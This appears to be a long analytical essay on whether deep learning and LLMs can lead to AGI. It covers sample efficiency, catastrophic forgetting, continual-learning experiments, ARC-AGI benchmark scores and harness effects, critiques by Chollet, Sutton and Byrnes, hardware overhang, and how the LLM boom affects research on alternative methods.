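LeCun calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about twice as many bytes of data as an LLM is trained on, but almost all of the child's data is visual, and the LLM is trained on far more words. A child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of about 13, while the LLM's 20 trillion tokens are roughly 15 trillion words, or about 150,000 times as many.

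Part of this gap exists because companies had plenty of text and little reason to develop models that could learn from less. In the BabyLM challenge, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues ran in 2023, teams could train on at most 100 million words. The winning design did better on the challenge's tests, mostly of grammar and simple language understanding, than models trained on trillions of words. However, it went through its small collection hundreds of times, so it didn't save compute.

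Game-playing programs have also come to need less practice. DeepMind's Atari player of 2015 practised each game for the equivalent of 38 days. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero reached a similar level after two hours a game, and its median score was slightly above that of human testers who had practised for about as long. It learned to predict the results of its moves and used those predictions to plan. Unlike the testers, it started with no knowledge of keys or ladders. But it learned each game separately, so mastering one didn't help it with the next.

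Defenders of deep learning often say that pretraining should be compared with evolution as well as childhood, since a baby's brain starts with structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. The comparison is only partly fair, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of data and so can give a child useful ways of learning but not the contents of a library.

Poor sample efficiency is also less of an obstacle to AGI than it sounds, because a company can train a model once and then copy it, while firms have to train each new accountant separately. The inefficiency is a serious problem where examples are scarce, as with a new product, one firm's habits or a scientific question that nobody has studied.

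### Why training overwrites old skills

Gradient descent lowers the loss on the data it is given. If old tasks are missing from that data, nothing in the procedure protects them. A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Its output is

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2.$$

Suppose a model that adds two weighted inputs has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. Now it has to learn to output 3 for the input (1, 0). The second input is zero, so training changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3. The new answer is right, but the model now outputs 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1). Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

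The model can answer both questions correctly with weights of 3 and −1, and it reaches those weights if training alternates between the two questions. This remedy is called replay, and developers use a version of it when they mix old data into the training of a new model. It works well, but someone has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a cheaper method in 2017. They added a penalty for moving weights that had mattered to the old task:

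$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where θ* is the old value of a weight, F estimates its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight example this leaves the first weight somewhere between 1 and 3, and both answers are partly wrong. The penalty judges each weight separately, so it can't discover that lowering the second weight would compensate for raising the first.

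Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that networks trained on one image task after another gradually became worse at learning the next. On a long series of two-way classification tasks, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. The team largely prevented this decline by continually resetting a few little-used units to random values, which suggests that the problem lies in ordinary training rather than in layered networks themselves.

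Companies have other reasons to keep a released model fixed. Millions of customers use the same parameters, so if the model kept learning, what it learned from one firm's documents could leak to another. A model that changes every day also needs new safety tests daily.

### What learning in the context window can replace

A released model can still learn within its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at one time. GPT-3 picked up tasks from its prompt this way. One example of a task can be enough, and the model keeps its old skills because its parameters don't change.

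Google tested this in 2024 with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Its model Gemini 1.5 was given a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences in its context window, and it translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all of this ability comes from the translated sentences and very little from the grammatical explanations. So the context window can replace memorising examples, at least for a while, but it is less clear that it can replace studying a theory.

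The model loses what it learned in a session when that session ends, unless it or the surrounding software saves notes. A million tokens is about eight novels' worth of text, and a working agent can fill that in days. The software then has to drop the oldest material or have the model summarise it. A summary preserves a client's address much better than it preserves a sense of which of the client's complaints to take seriously. The model also has to reread its notes every session, whereas an experienced employee remembers what they have learned.

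### Results on lasting learning from 2025 and 2026

Several groups have therefore tried to write new material into the parameters without damaging what is already stored there. Jessy Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, gave a small model a memory with a very large number of slots, only a few of which are used for each token. To teach the model new facts, they changed only the slots used much more for those facts than for other text. This lowered the model's score on a test of older knowledge by 11%, compared with 89% for ordinary training and 71% for a common method that trains only a small add-on. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods.

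Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT had a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage, write out its implications and train on them. The model earned a reward if it could then answer questions without seeing the passage. Accuracy rose from 33.5%, after training on the passage alone, to 47%. As the model trained on more passages, it forgot the earlier ones.

In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues demonstrated a way for a model to retain what it learns in its context window. They showed one copy of a model an expert's worked example and trained another copy, which had not seen the example, to respond as the first did. The trained copy scored 70% on science questions, compared with 66% after ordinary training on the examples, and its earlier abilities stayed roughly the same. The team also used the method to teach a model new facts about recent natural disasters. The model scored 98%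 on questions that required reasoning from those facts, compared with 80% after ordinary training.

These results are a real improvement on those of a few years ago, and all of them use deep learning. But they involve only a few skills or a modest number of facts. An employee learns thousands of connected things over a year, mostly without anyone telling them whether they are right, and no published experiment comes close to that.

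### Patel's argument about learning on the job

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever, explained why the lack of continual learning had led him to push back his own forecast for AGI. He had spent over a hundred hours building small LLM tools for his podcast, for tasks such as rewriting transcripts. The models did each task passably but never got better at it. He argued that people are useful largely because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise.

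He compared using an LLM to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn on the job as easily as a person, for any white-collar work.

The best reply came from two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, on Patel's own podcast. They thought even if algorithms stopped improving, companies could automate most white-collar work within about five years by collecting enough data on each job. A model already trained on the work of ten thousand accountants doesn't need to learn accounting at the office. But Patel guessed that without further progress, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would be automated away.

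The reply works for the parts of a job that are the same everywhere, but less well for what is specific to one employer, which is most of what Patel was complaining about. Longer context windows and better notes are more likely to help there. His argument is also more about when AGI will arrive than about whether deep learning can produce it. He expects someone to solve continual learning, and rapid change after that, because copies of one model could learn different jobs and pool what they learned.

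### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, a software engineer who created the deep learning library Keras, thinks the usual tests measure the wrong thing. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skill over a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Leaving out some weights, his formula is an average over tasks of

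$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent, unless she had already mastered a similar game. The Decoder, a German technology site, reported that Chollet has also compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

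The definition includes something that exam scores don't measure. If a company can produce skill at any task with enough training data, a high score shows mainly that it had the data. But efficiency at learning may not be all there is to intelligence. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts it as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. The definition also poses a practical difficulty for forecasters, because an employer who needs a contract checked doesn't care how many cases the system needed to learn law.

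### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet built a test to match the definition. In an ARC-AGI-1 task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The tasks draw on notions such as objects, symmetry, and inside versus outside. Each task has its own rule, so memorising other tasks should help very little. People take about 30 seconds per task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its rules combine several steps, and people take about five minutes per task.

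ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games, most of them in two private sets of 55. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Every game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

Scoring depends on the number of actions. If a person needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the level's score is, apart from a cap for very fast solutions,

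$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

The Foundation says that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. A typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that people reliably score over 90%, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate unless he means finishing games rather than the efficiency score.

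| Benchmark | Early score | Later | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) | over 90% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 0% (GPT-4.5, 2025) | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, 2025) | over 90% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

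The first ARC benchmark lasted longest. In 2020, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations solved about 20% of the private tasks, while GPT-3 solved none. Four years later, larger language models had reached 5%. Then o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet said that o3 adapted to new tasks in a way never before seen in the GPT family. He also noted that OpenAI had trained the system on the public ARC tasks.

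This history counts against the simplest version of the scaling hypothesis because, according to the Foundation, base models that answer without long reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But it supports the broader claim that networks developed from those models can do well on the test, since reasoning models did.

### One model with two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model on the same private games. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes each new screen to the model and returns its moves to the game.

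The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike. A model can carry forward the notes it chooses to write, but it loses the private reasoning behind each move. OpenAI had complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every move, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes, and once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while producing a sixth as much output.

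ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness allows both. Astra scored 99.9% with it for about $19,000, compared with 62.7% for about $26,000 with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning set to "none", Astra reached 96.7% in the Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard score.

The 99.9% can't be compared with Sol's 7.8% on the private games, because the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Under the same conditions, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

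ARC Prize wants the Standard score because it thinks a future AGI should manage with its own notes. But people who play the games don't lose their train of thought after every move, so the Adapter score seems the fairer comparison with a human player. The gap between the two scores shows how much Astra's learning depends on short-term memory. Neither harness changes the parameters, so Astra retains nothing it learned once the games are over, and even a perfect score is no evidence of continual learning.

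Outsiders have less evidence for judging other harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its harness, compared with 30.16% officially. ARC Prize doesn't normally verify such scores. In ARC Prize's own early trials, a hand-made strategy left Claude Opus 4.6 at 0% on one game but raised it from 0% to 97.1% on another, a score that mostly reflected the intelligence of the people who wrote the strategy.

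### Whether training and search explain the scores

Some evidence supports the suspicion that companies train for the test. While Gemini 3 was working on ARC puzzles, its reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the right colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. The Foundation inferred that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. A developer could also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions by program and train on the successful attempts. The private test puzzles would then differ from the training puzzles only in their details.

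ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder because its private games are designed to differ from the 25 public ones. But a company could still build thousands of unexplained grid games of its own to train on, and outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data to check whether it did.

The denominator in Chollet's formula includes both a model's experience of the new task and what the model brought to it. The benchmark measures the experience by counting the actions the model takes in the game, but it can't measure what the model brought, which may be huge for a network trained on much of the internet and unknown amounts of practice. Astra could therefore beat people at ARC-AGI-3 and still be less intelligent than they are by the definition the test was built to serve. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a related worry, that the benchmark ends up measuring aptitude for one kind of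 puzzle.

A narrow system can achieve a modest ARC score, even without a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a symbolic program that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for less than a hundredth of a cent per task. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by hand-written notions of shape and pattern. Combined with the neural network that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, it reached 31.5% on the contest leaderboard.

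Critics who complain about costly search are right about the money. If Astra played each of the 55 semi-private games once, its best run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. But Astra wasn't trying moves at random. In the Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in its own shorthand, with coordinates, rules and plans several moves long. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, but says it didn't. Any search happened in the model's reasoning, which isn't included in the score.

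Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra tied with Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index and did worse than Sol on a test of workplace tasks. If Astra had become eight times better at learning in general, these scores should have improved too. The results suggest that its gain was narrower, although those tests depend more on knowledge and professional polish than on quick learning.

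When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After the Astra result, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast for AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which doesn't give the new date. ARC Prize's post, which he reviewed, calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says Astra is not AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals. In the abstract of his 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he had written that large-scale pretraining had plateaued on true generalisation. This is consistent with his response to Astra, since reasoning and memory produced the recent gains.

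The scores refute the claim that systems built on LLMs can't adapt to anything unfamiliar, but they don't show how much hidden practice the adaptation took. Testing the systems on a new kind of task, kept secret until the day of the test, could help settle that.

### Sutton on learning from experience

Probably no such test would satisfy Richard Sutton. In September 2025 he told Patel that LLMs were a dead end, which surprised people who had cited his essay *The Bitter Lesson* in support of them. He said that an LLM learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen and changes when its actions have unexpected results. An LLM's parameters stay the same however unexpected a user's reply is. He also argued that predicting the next token isn't a real goal, because it does nothing to the world, and that without a goal there is no right or wrong action to learn from.

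Sutton's alternative is an agent that learns continually from its own stream of actions, observations and rewards, with no separate training phase. Patel suggested that an LLM could be a good starting point for such an agent. Sutton replied that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to have trouble moving beyond it, and that methods which learn from experience alone eventually outperform theirs. His best example is Go, where AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games and won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had started from human games and beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

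But a game of Go always ends with a winner, so even a beginner playing itself gets useful feedback. A beginner who tries to write a tax program by typing random characters will never receive a reward. DeepSeek's method also needs some attempts to succeed, but pretraining brings the model to that point, and reinforcement learning then gives it the goal that Sutton says it lacks. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues that animals don't start from nothing either, since a newborn zebra can run within an hour. He calls pretraining a "crappy" form of evolution.

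This answers the claim that LLMs can't have goals, but not Sutton's complaint that they stop learning when their developers stop training them. He is right about that for today's products. His own research uses neural networks, so the agent he wants would very likely pass the composition test.

### Byrnes on the brain's learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how brain-like AI might work, draws a more radical conclusion in "Foom & Doom", two essays from 2025. He predicts that LLMs will level off below AGI and that a different, more brain-like method will overtake them.

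He points out that tens of thousands of years ago, humans had roughly the brains they have now and no books. Over the generations they invented farming, mathematics, science and industry without examples to learn from. He infers that the brain contains a learning algorithm that can keep working things out indefinitely. He argues that LLMs get most of their ability from text in which people had already done that work, and that they soon reach the limits of what they can figure out for themselves in a context window.

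He also thinks that the algorithm is fairly simple. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, looks much the same in the areas for vision, language and planning, which suggests one general method with different inputs. And it should need little compute. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. At that rate, twenty years of life take

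$$10^{15} \times 6.3\times10^{8}\ \text{s} \approx 6\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP},$$

about a quarter of what Google used to train PaLM in 2022. Carlsmith's estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, but even the high end is within reach of a large company. If Byrnes is right, someone who finds the algorithm will have more than enough computers, and the step from a puzzling research result to a superhuman system could be short. Progress in LLMs would give almost no warning of it.

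The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that such an algorithm exists to the claim that someone will find it before LLMs reach AGI. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for over a century without extracting a working program from it, and even a simple method can take decades to find. Evolution may also have built more into the brain's starting state and reward system than the cortex's uniformity suggests. In any case, LLM developers don't need the most efficient algorithm if a less efficient one reaches AGI first.

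Byrnes's claim about what LLMs can work out for themselves has also become harder to defend since 2025. LLMs have produced program-checked proofs of new theorems, which go beyond what people had written, and Astra learned games whose rules no text describes. Byrnes can answer that mathematical proofs can be checked automatically and that an ARC game lasts a few hundred moves, whereas humanity kept building on its own discoveries for millennia. A fair test would be to cut a group of AI agents off from new human data for the equivalent of many years, let them update their own parameters, and see whether their knowledge kept growing or they began to repeat themselves.

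## Indirect help through money, computers and people

If Byrnes is right, the first AGI will run on an algorithm that today's networks don't contain. Deep learning could still bring AGI sooner, because it has attracted money, chips and researchers that a new method could use. It could also delay AGI by keeping those resources on other work.

### What video games did for deep learning

Deep learning itself once had indirect help from the video game industry. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet in an annual image-recognition contest, in which a program had five guesses at what each photograph showed. AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, and the runner-up missed it 26.2% of the time. They had trained AlexNet in under a week on two Nvidia graphics cards, which sold for about $500 each and were marketed to people who played video games. Graphics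 cards do huge numbers of simple sums in parallel to work out the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, and training a neural network takes the same kind of sums.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, connect this to what Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds partly because suitable hardware happens to exist. Many of the main ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could not use them at scale until the 2010s.

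Gaming fails the composition test, since no part of AlexNet was a game. It passes the counterfactual test because deep learning would have advanced later without it, though probably by a few years rather than decades. In the year AlexNet appeared, Google trained a large network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores, so a rich company could have managed without graphics cards. Gamers had paid for the development of graphics cards that a university group could afford.

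The precedent is less encouraging for a successor to deep learning than it looks. By 2012 deep learning was decades old and had been held back by a lack of fast hardware and labelled pictures. Today the hardware exists, but if the sceptics are right, nobody has yet invented the successor.

### Money

Investment in deep learning can help only if some of it reaches people working on the other method, and if those people are short of money as well as ideas. The first condition holds at least for LeCun. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that investors valued AMI Labs at $3.5 billion when it raised $1.03 billion, the largest first funding round for any European start-up. Nvidia, one of the investors, earns most of its money from chips for the kind of AI that LeCun wants to replace. A company with no product probably could not have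 raised so much if chatbots had not made investors eager to invest in AI.

The second condition is harder to check. A billion dollars pays for salaries and experiments, which helps if researchers already have the right idea among those they plan to try, but much less if nobody has thought of it yet.

### Chips that wait for a method

A hardware overhang exists when computers are already much more powerful than a new method needs, so developers can use the method at full scale as soon as somebody finds it.

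Suppose a method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to train an AGI, and running the AGI takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Suppose also that the compute used in the largest training runs has quadrupled each year since then, the low end of the range Sarma and colleagues report, and that each run takes 100 days.

| | Method found in 2020 | Method found in 2026 |
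|---|---|---|
| Largest training run at that time | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Wait until a company can train the AGI | about two and a half years | none, and training takes less than a day |
| Copies that the training computers can then run | about 1,200 | about 150,000 |

If someone finds the method now, the first AGI will have 150,000 copies almost at once. The world will not get the two and a half years of warning, from larger and better prototypes, that it would have had if someone had found the method in 2020.

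The chips affect how suddenly AGI arrives more than how early. If somebody found the method in 2026 but the largest computers were still those of 2020, and companies then expanded them fourfold a year, AGI would be delayed by two and a half years. The delay would be nearly six years if the method needed 10²⁷ FLOP, and about six months if it needed only the 6 × 10²³ FLOP of a twenty-year human life. These figures are probably too high, because companies would build faster once they saw the method working. The chips therefore bring the date forward most if the new method needs a great deal of compute. Byrnes thinks it needs little, so he should give them hardly any credit, except for letting researchers try out more ideas.

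The new method also has to suit the chips. AI chips are good at multiplying large tables of numbers, but a program that searches through symbolic rules does little of that. The symbolic ARC solver that Case and Danger built needs about 30 seconds per task on an ordinary processor. If AGI turns out to resemble this solver, the new data centres may be nearly useless for it.

### Researchers and their software

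*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that the number of papers accepted at five leading AI conferences rose from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025. Many of the people who wrote them know how to run a large experiment and would notice if a rival method started to work.

This helps only if the researchers would change fields, and there is good evidence that they can do so quickly. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords, but in 2025, 3,720 did. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban call such jumps phase transitions and contrast them with the steady growth of reinforcement learning. But all these researchers moved from one kind of deep learning to another, which is a much smaller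 change than moving to symbolic programs or the neuroscience of the cortex.

The same is true of their tools. The standard software for deep learning automates gradient descent, which improves a model through small changes. LeCun's networks can use it unchanged, but a method that builds programs out of discrete symbols can't, because there is no small change from "add" to "multiply". Chollet's research lab, Ndea, is looking for a symbolic counterpart to gradient descent, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of his March 2026 interview.

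### Finished parts

A new method would not have to solve vision or speech again if it could take a trained network and plug it in. Chollet's plan, as he described it in a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, relies on deep learning for more than the senses. He wants a system that searches for a short program which explains a few examples. The trouble with such a search is that the number of possible programs explodes. If each step of a program can be any of 50 operations, there are

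$$50^{10} \approx 10^{17}$$

programs of ten steps. If a neural network can narrow each step down to three likely operations, only 3¹⁰ remain, or about 59,000. The network would be supplying the intuition of a chess player who looks at only a few moves. Chollet also wants trained networks to store common sense and other knowledge, since he thinks intelligence without a large memory would have too little to work with. As the system solves problems, it would add useful pieces of program to a library for later use, according to The Decoder.

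If the first AGI looks like this, the removal test has a mixed result. The search does the reasoning but would never finish without the networks, so it would be odd to call deep learning a merely incidental help.

Parts that are already trained are less useful to someone who wants to train a whole system together. In JEPA, the encoder has to learn which details the predictor can do without, so an encoder from a different system may keep the wrong details. Engineers could still start from that encoder's parameters and train them further.

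### Learning from failures

LeCun tried for a decade to learn from pixels and failed, so he switched to predicting summaries. A failure can save other researchers years if they hear about it and draw the right conclusion.

Outside researchers often don't hear about what the big laboratories find. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet said that these laboratories had tried his ARC puzzles but hadn't published their results because they were bad. His co-founder Mike Knoop added that OpenAI had left the technical details out of its GPT-4 paper, although open publication had produced the transformer and LLMs. Public benchmarks make up for some of this, because anyone could see that larger and larger base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, whatever their developers chose to publish.

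It is hard to draw the right conclusion from a model's failure. GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test, but PaLM later passed it with a similar design. A researcher who had taken GPT-3's failure as proof that its design was wrong would have wasted time on a replacement.

### Chollet's estimate of the delay

In that June 2024 interview, Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI "by quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years". His reasons were that OpenAI had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that the excitement over LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", so that money and people went only to LLMs. He called LLMs an off-ramp on the road to AGI. He also said that progress was faster around 2015, when a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, because they explored more directions.

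The mechanism is believable, but the number is too large for it. Only four years had passed since GPT-3. If the research that AGI needs had stopped completely in 2020 and started again on the day of the interview, AGI would be about four years late. Most of the delay therefore has to lie in the future. Take again the method with a 5% chance a year and an expected wait of 20 years, and suppose that the LLM boom halves this chance for as long as it lasts. If the boom lasts n years, the expected delay in years is

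$$20\,(1 - 0.975^{n}).$$

A five-year delay requires a boom of about 11 years, and a ten-year delay requires one of about 27. The damage could be worse if skills are lost or whole research groups break up, but Chollet didn't mention either possibility.

His comparison with 2015 is also loose. The number of papers at the five conferences grew about sixfold between 2017 and 2024. The number of people who use or study AI may have grown much more, but most of them were never going to look for a new theory of intelligence.

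### Whether research has narrowed

Economists have a theory of how a field can get stuck with an inferior method. A company that keeps working on an alternative pays the whole cost, but its competitors share the benefit if the alternative succeeds. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers therefore crowd into the leading technology, even though everyone would be better off if some of them worked on something else. Early success makes this worse. Once graphics cards made deep learning practical, it attracted money for more data and better chips, which made it even more attractive.

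To find out whether this was happening, Klinger and colleagues collected preprints up to August 2020, used software to sort the AI papers into several hundred topics and measured diversity in three ways. The simplest measure adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher number means less diversity. Four equal topics give 0.25, while one topic with 70% and three with 10% each give 0.52. Another measure accounts for how different the topics are, and the third covers only the range of topics, regardless of how many papers each one has. They concluded that diversity had stagnated in recent years. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics and had more influence than purely academic ones, and topics connected with symbolic methods had become less prominent.

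This supports the general worry about deep learning better than it supports Chollet's charge against OpenAI, because the data shows stagnation rather than decline and ends three months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) covers the later period by comparing the vocabulary of scientific papers before and after 2022. 

Computer science papers have become more similar to each other, while the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics has hardly changed. The study attributes the change in computer science to the field's growing focus on deep learning and generative AI. However, much of the similarity between papers comes from their format, and the result doesn't distinguish LLMs from other kinds of deep learning.

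LLMs have taken a growing share of conference papers, but other work has grown too, when it should have shrunk if "everyone is just doing LLMs". Subtracting the papers with "language model" among their keywords from Khanbayov and Kurban's totals leaves about 8,400 papers for 2022 and about 16,100 for 2025. Keywords miss some papers on LLMs, and much of the remainder is other kinds of deep learning, so this growth offers little reassurance to someone who thinks AGI needs symbols. Paper counts also don't show who gets the large computers.

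The number of people working on the method that AGI needs matters most, but nobody can measure it because nobody knows which method that is.

### LeCun's advice to students

In May 2024 LeCun advised students who want to build the next generation of AI not to work on LLMs. His reason was partly practical, although people quote the advice as a warning that LLMs are a dead end. Large companies already dominate LLM research, and a student with a few graphics cards can add little. If students follow the advice, universities will explore other approaches, so the companies' concentration on LLMs will do less harm.

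By June 2026 he was complaining that Silicon Valley had become "LLM-pilled" and was producing a "monoculture", according to Observer. He also said that building better language models could be one path forward, though "kind of a slow way". This is a milder criticism than Chollet's, because he accepts that better language models could still bring progress.

LeCun's career supports both sides. AMI Labs grew out of a project at Meta that Mark Zuckerberg supported. The project lost favour when Meta set out to catch up with its competitors, as one would expect if the detour claim is right. LeCun then left and found investors within months, which supports the other side.

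### If the money runs out

A collapse in investment could do more damage than the boom. Investors who lose money on LLMs may refuse to fund anything called AI, and a laboratory with no product would be among the first to close. People were already talking about an AI bubble in 2025. That October, Karpathy said in an interview that AGI was still about a decade away, and the head of a prediction-market company wrote that if the interview didn't burst the bubble, nothing would (Fortune, 2025).

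Neural networks were themselves "practically a dead field" when LeCun was a student in the 1980s, according to a Financial Times profile reproduced in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*. He looked for others who still worked on them and found Hinton. So a small group can keep a method alive while most of the field neglects it, but the neglect may last decades.

The collapse would count as a delay caused by deep learning only if funding for the successor fell below what it would have been without the boom. That could happen if investors stayed away for a long time. But a crash would also leave behind cheap computers and unemployed experts. After the dot-com crash of 2000, internet companies made good use of fibre-optic cable that bankrupt firms had laid. Chips go out of date much faster than cable, so a successor would have to appear within a few years to benefit from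 them.

### Who pays for the alternatives

Most of the money spent on LLMs would probably not have gone to AI otherwise, whereas the detour claim assumes that it would have gone to other methods. If a field spends $100 million a year and gives half to alternatives, they get $50 million. If a boom then raises total spending to $2 billion and their share drops to 5%, they get $100 million. The boom harms them only if their share falls by a larger factor than total spending rises, or if it raises salaries and chip prices so much that their larger budget buys less than the smaller one did.

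Companies that sell LLMs also pay for some of the alternatives directly. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* surveys start-ups that are mostly pursuing world models or reinforcement learning, and adds that Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for large models that simulate the world. A laboratory that fears being overtaken has good reason to fund alternatives, but it will prefer ones that resemble what it already has, so a brain-like algorithm or a symbolic learner may still find few backers.

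The methods may also be less separate than the complaint implies. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that he found it extraordinarily vindicating that Astra builds symbolic models of the ARC games it plays, because he had campaigned for this approach for nearly a decade. He doesn't know how robust this ability is, and OpenAI has not explained how the system works. If he has understood it correctly, money for LLMs has paid for progress on symbolic methods, which LLMs were supposed to be depriving of resources.

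Chollet's complaint about secrecy is also somewhat weaker now. DeepSeek published how it trained R1 only seven months after his complaint, although the leading American companies still keep most of their methods secret.

### What Chollet thinks now

In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the quotation about five to ten years, which dates from 2024.

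Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), the March interview, is a better guide to his present view. According to Summify, he said that scaling LLMs gets results and drives progress but is probably not the best path, and that similar investment in older ideas such as genetic algorithms could lead to comparable breakthroughs. So he still thinks the field puts too much into one method. He gave his own lab's approach a 10–15% chance of success.

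Chollet's estimate that OpenAI delayed AGI by five to ten years is hard to reconcile with his own forecast. In the same interview he predicted AGI by about 2030, and he moved that forecast earlier after Astra's result. If AGI arrives in 2030, his estimate implies that it would have arrived between 2020 and 2025 without the delay. Hardly anyone believes that, and Chollet probably doesn't either.

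## Language models as researchers who might find the next method

Chollet's complaint about lost years assumes that researchers are scarce, so work on chatbots takes them away from other approaches. If language models can do research, they ease that scarcity. They could also bring AGI soon without becoming AGI themselves, by finding a method that produces it, whether that is the brain-like algorithm Byrnes has in mind or something nobody has thought of.

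For LLMs to find the next method, they must be able to do most of the work of research. Companies measure how much LLMs speed up work on improving LLMs, and that speed-up must carry over to the search for a different method. Experiments, which take computers and time, must also not hold up the rest of the research.

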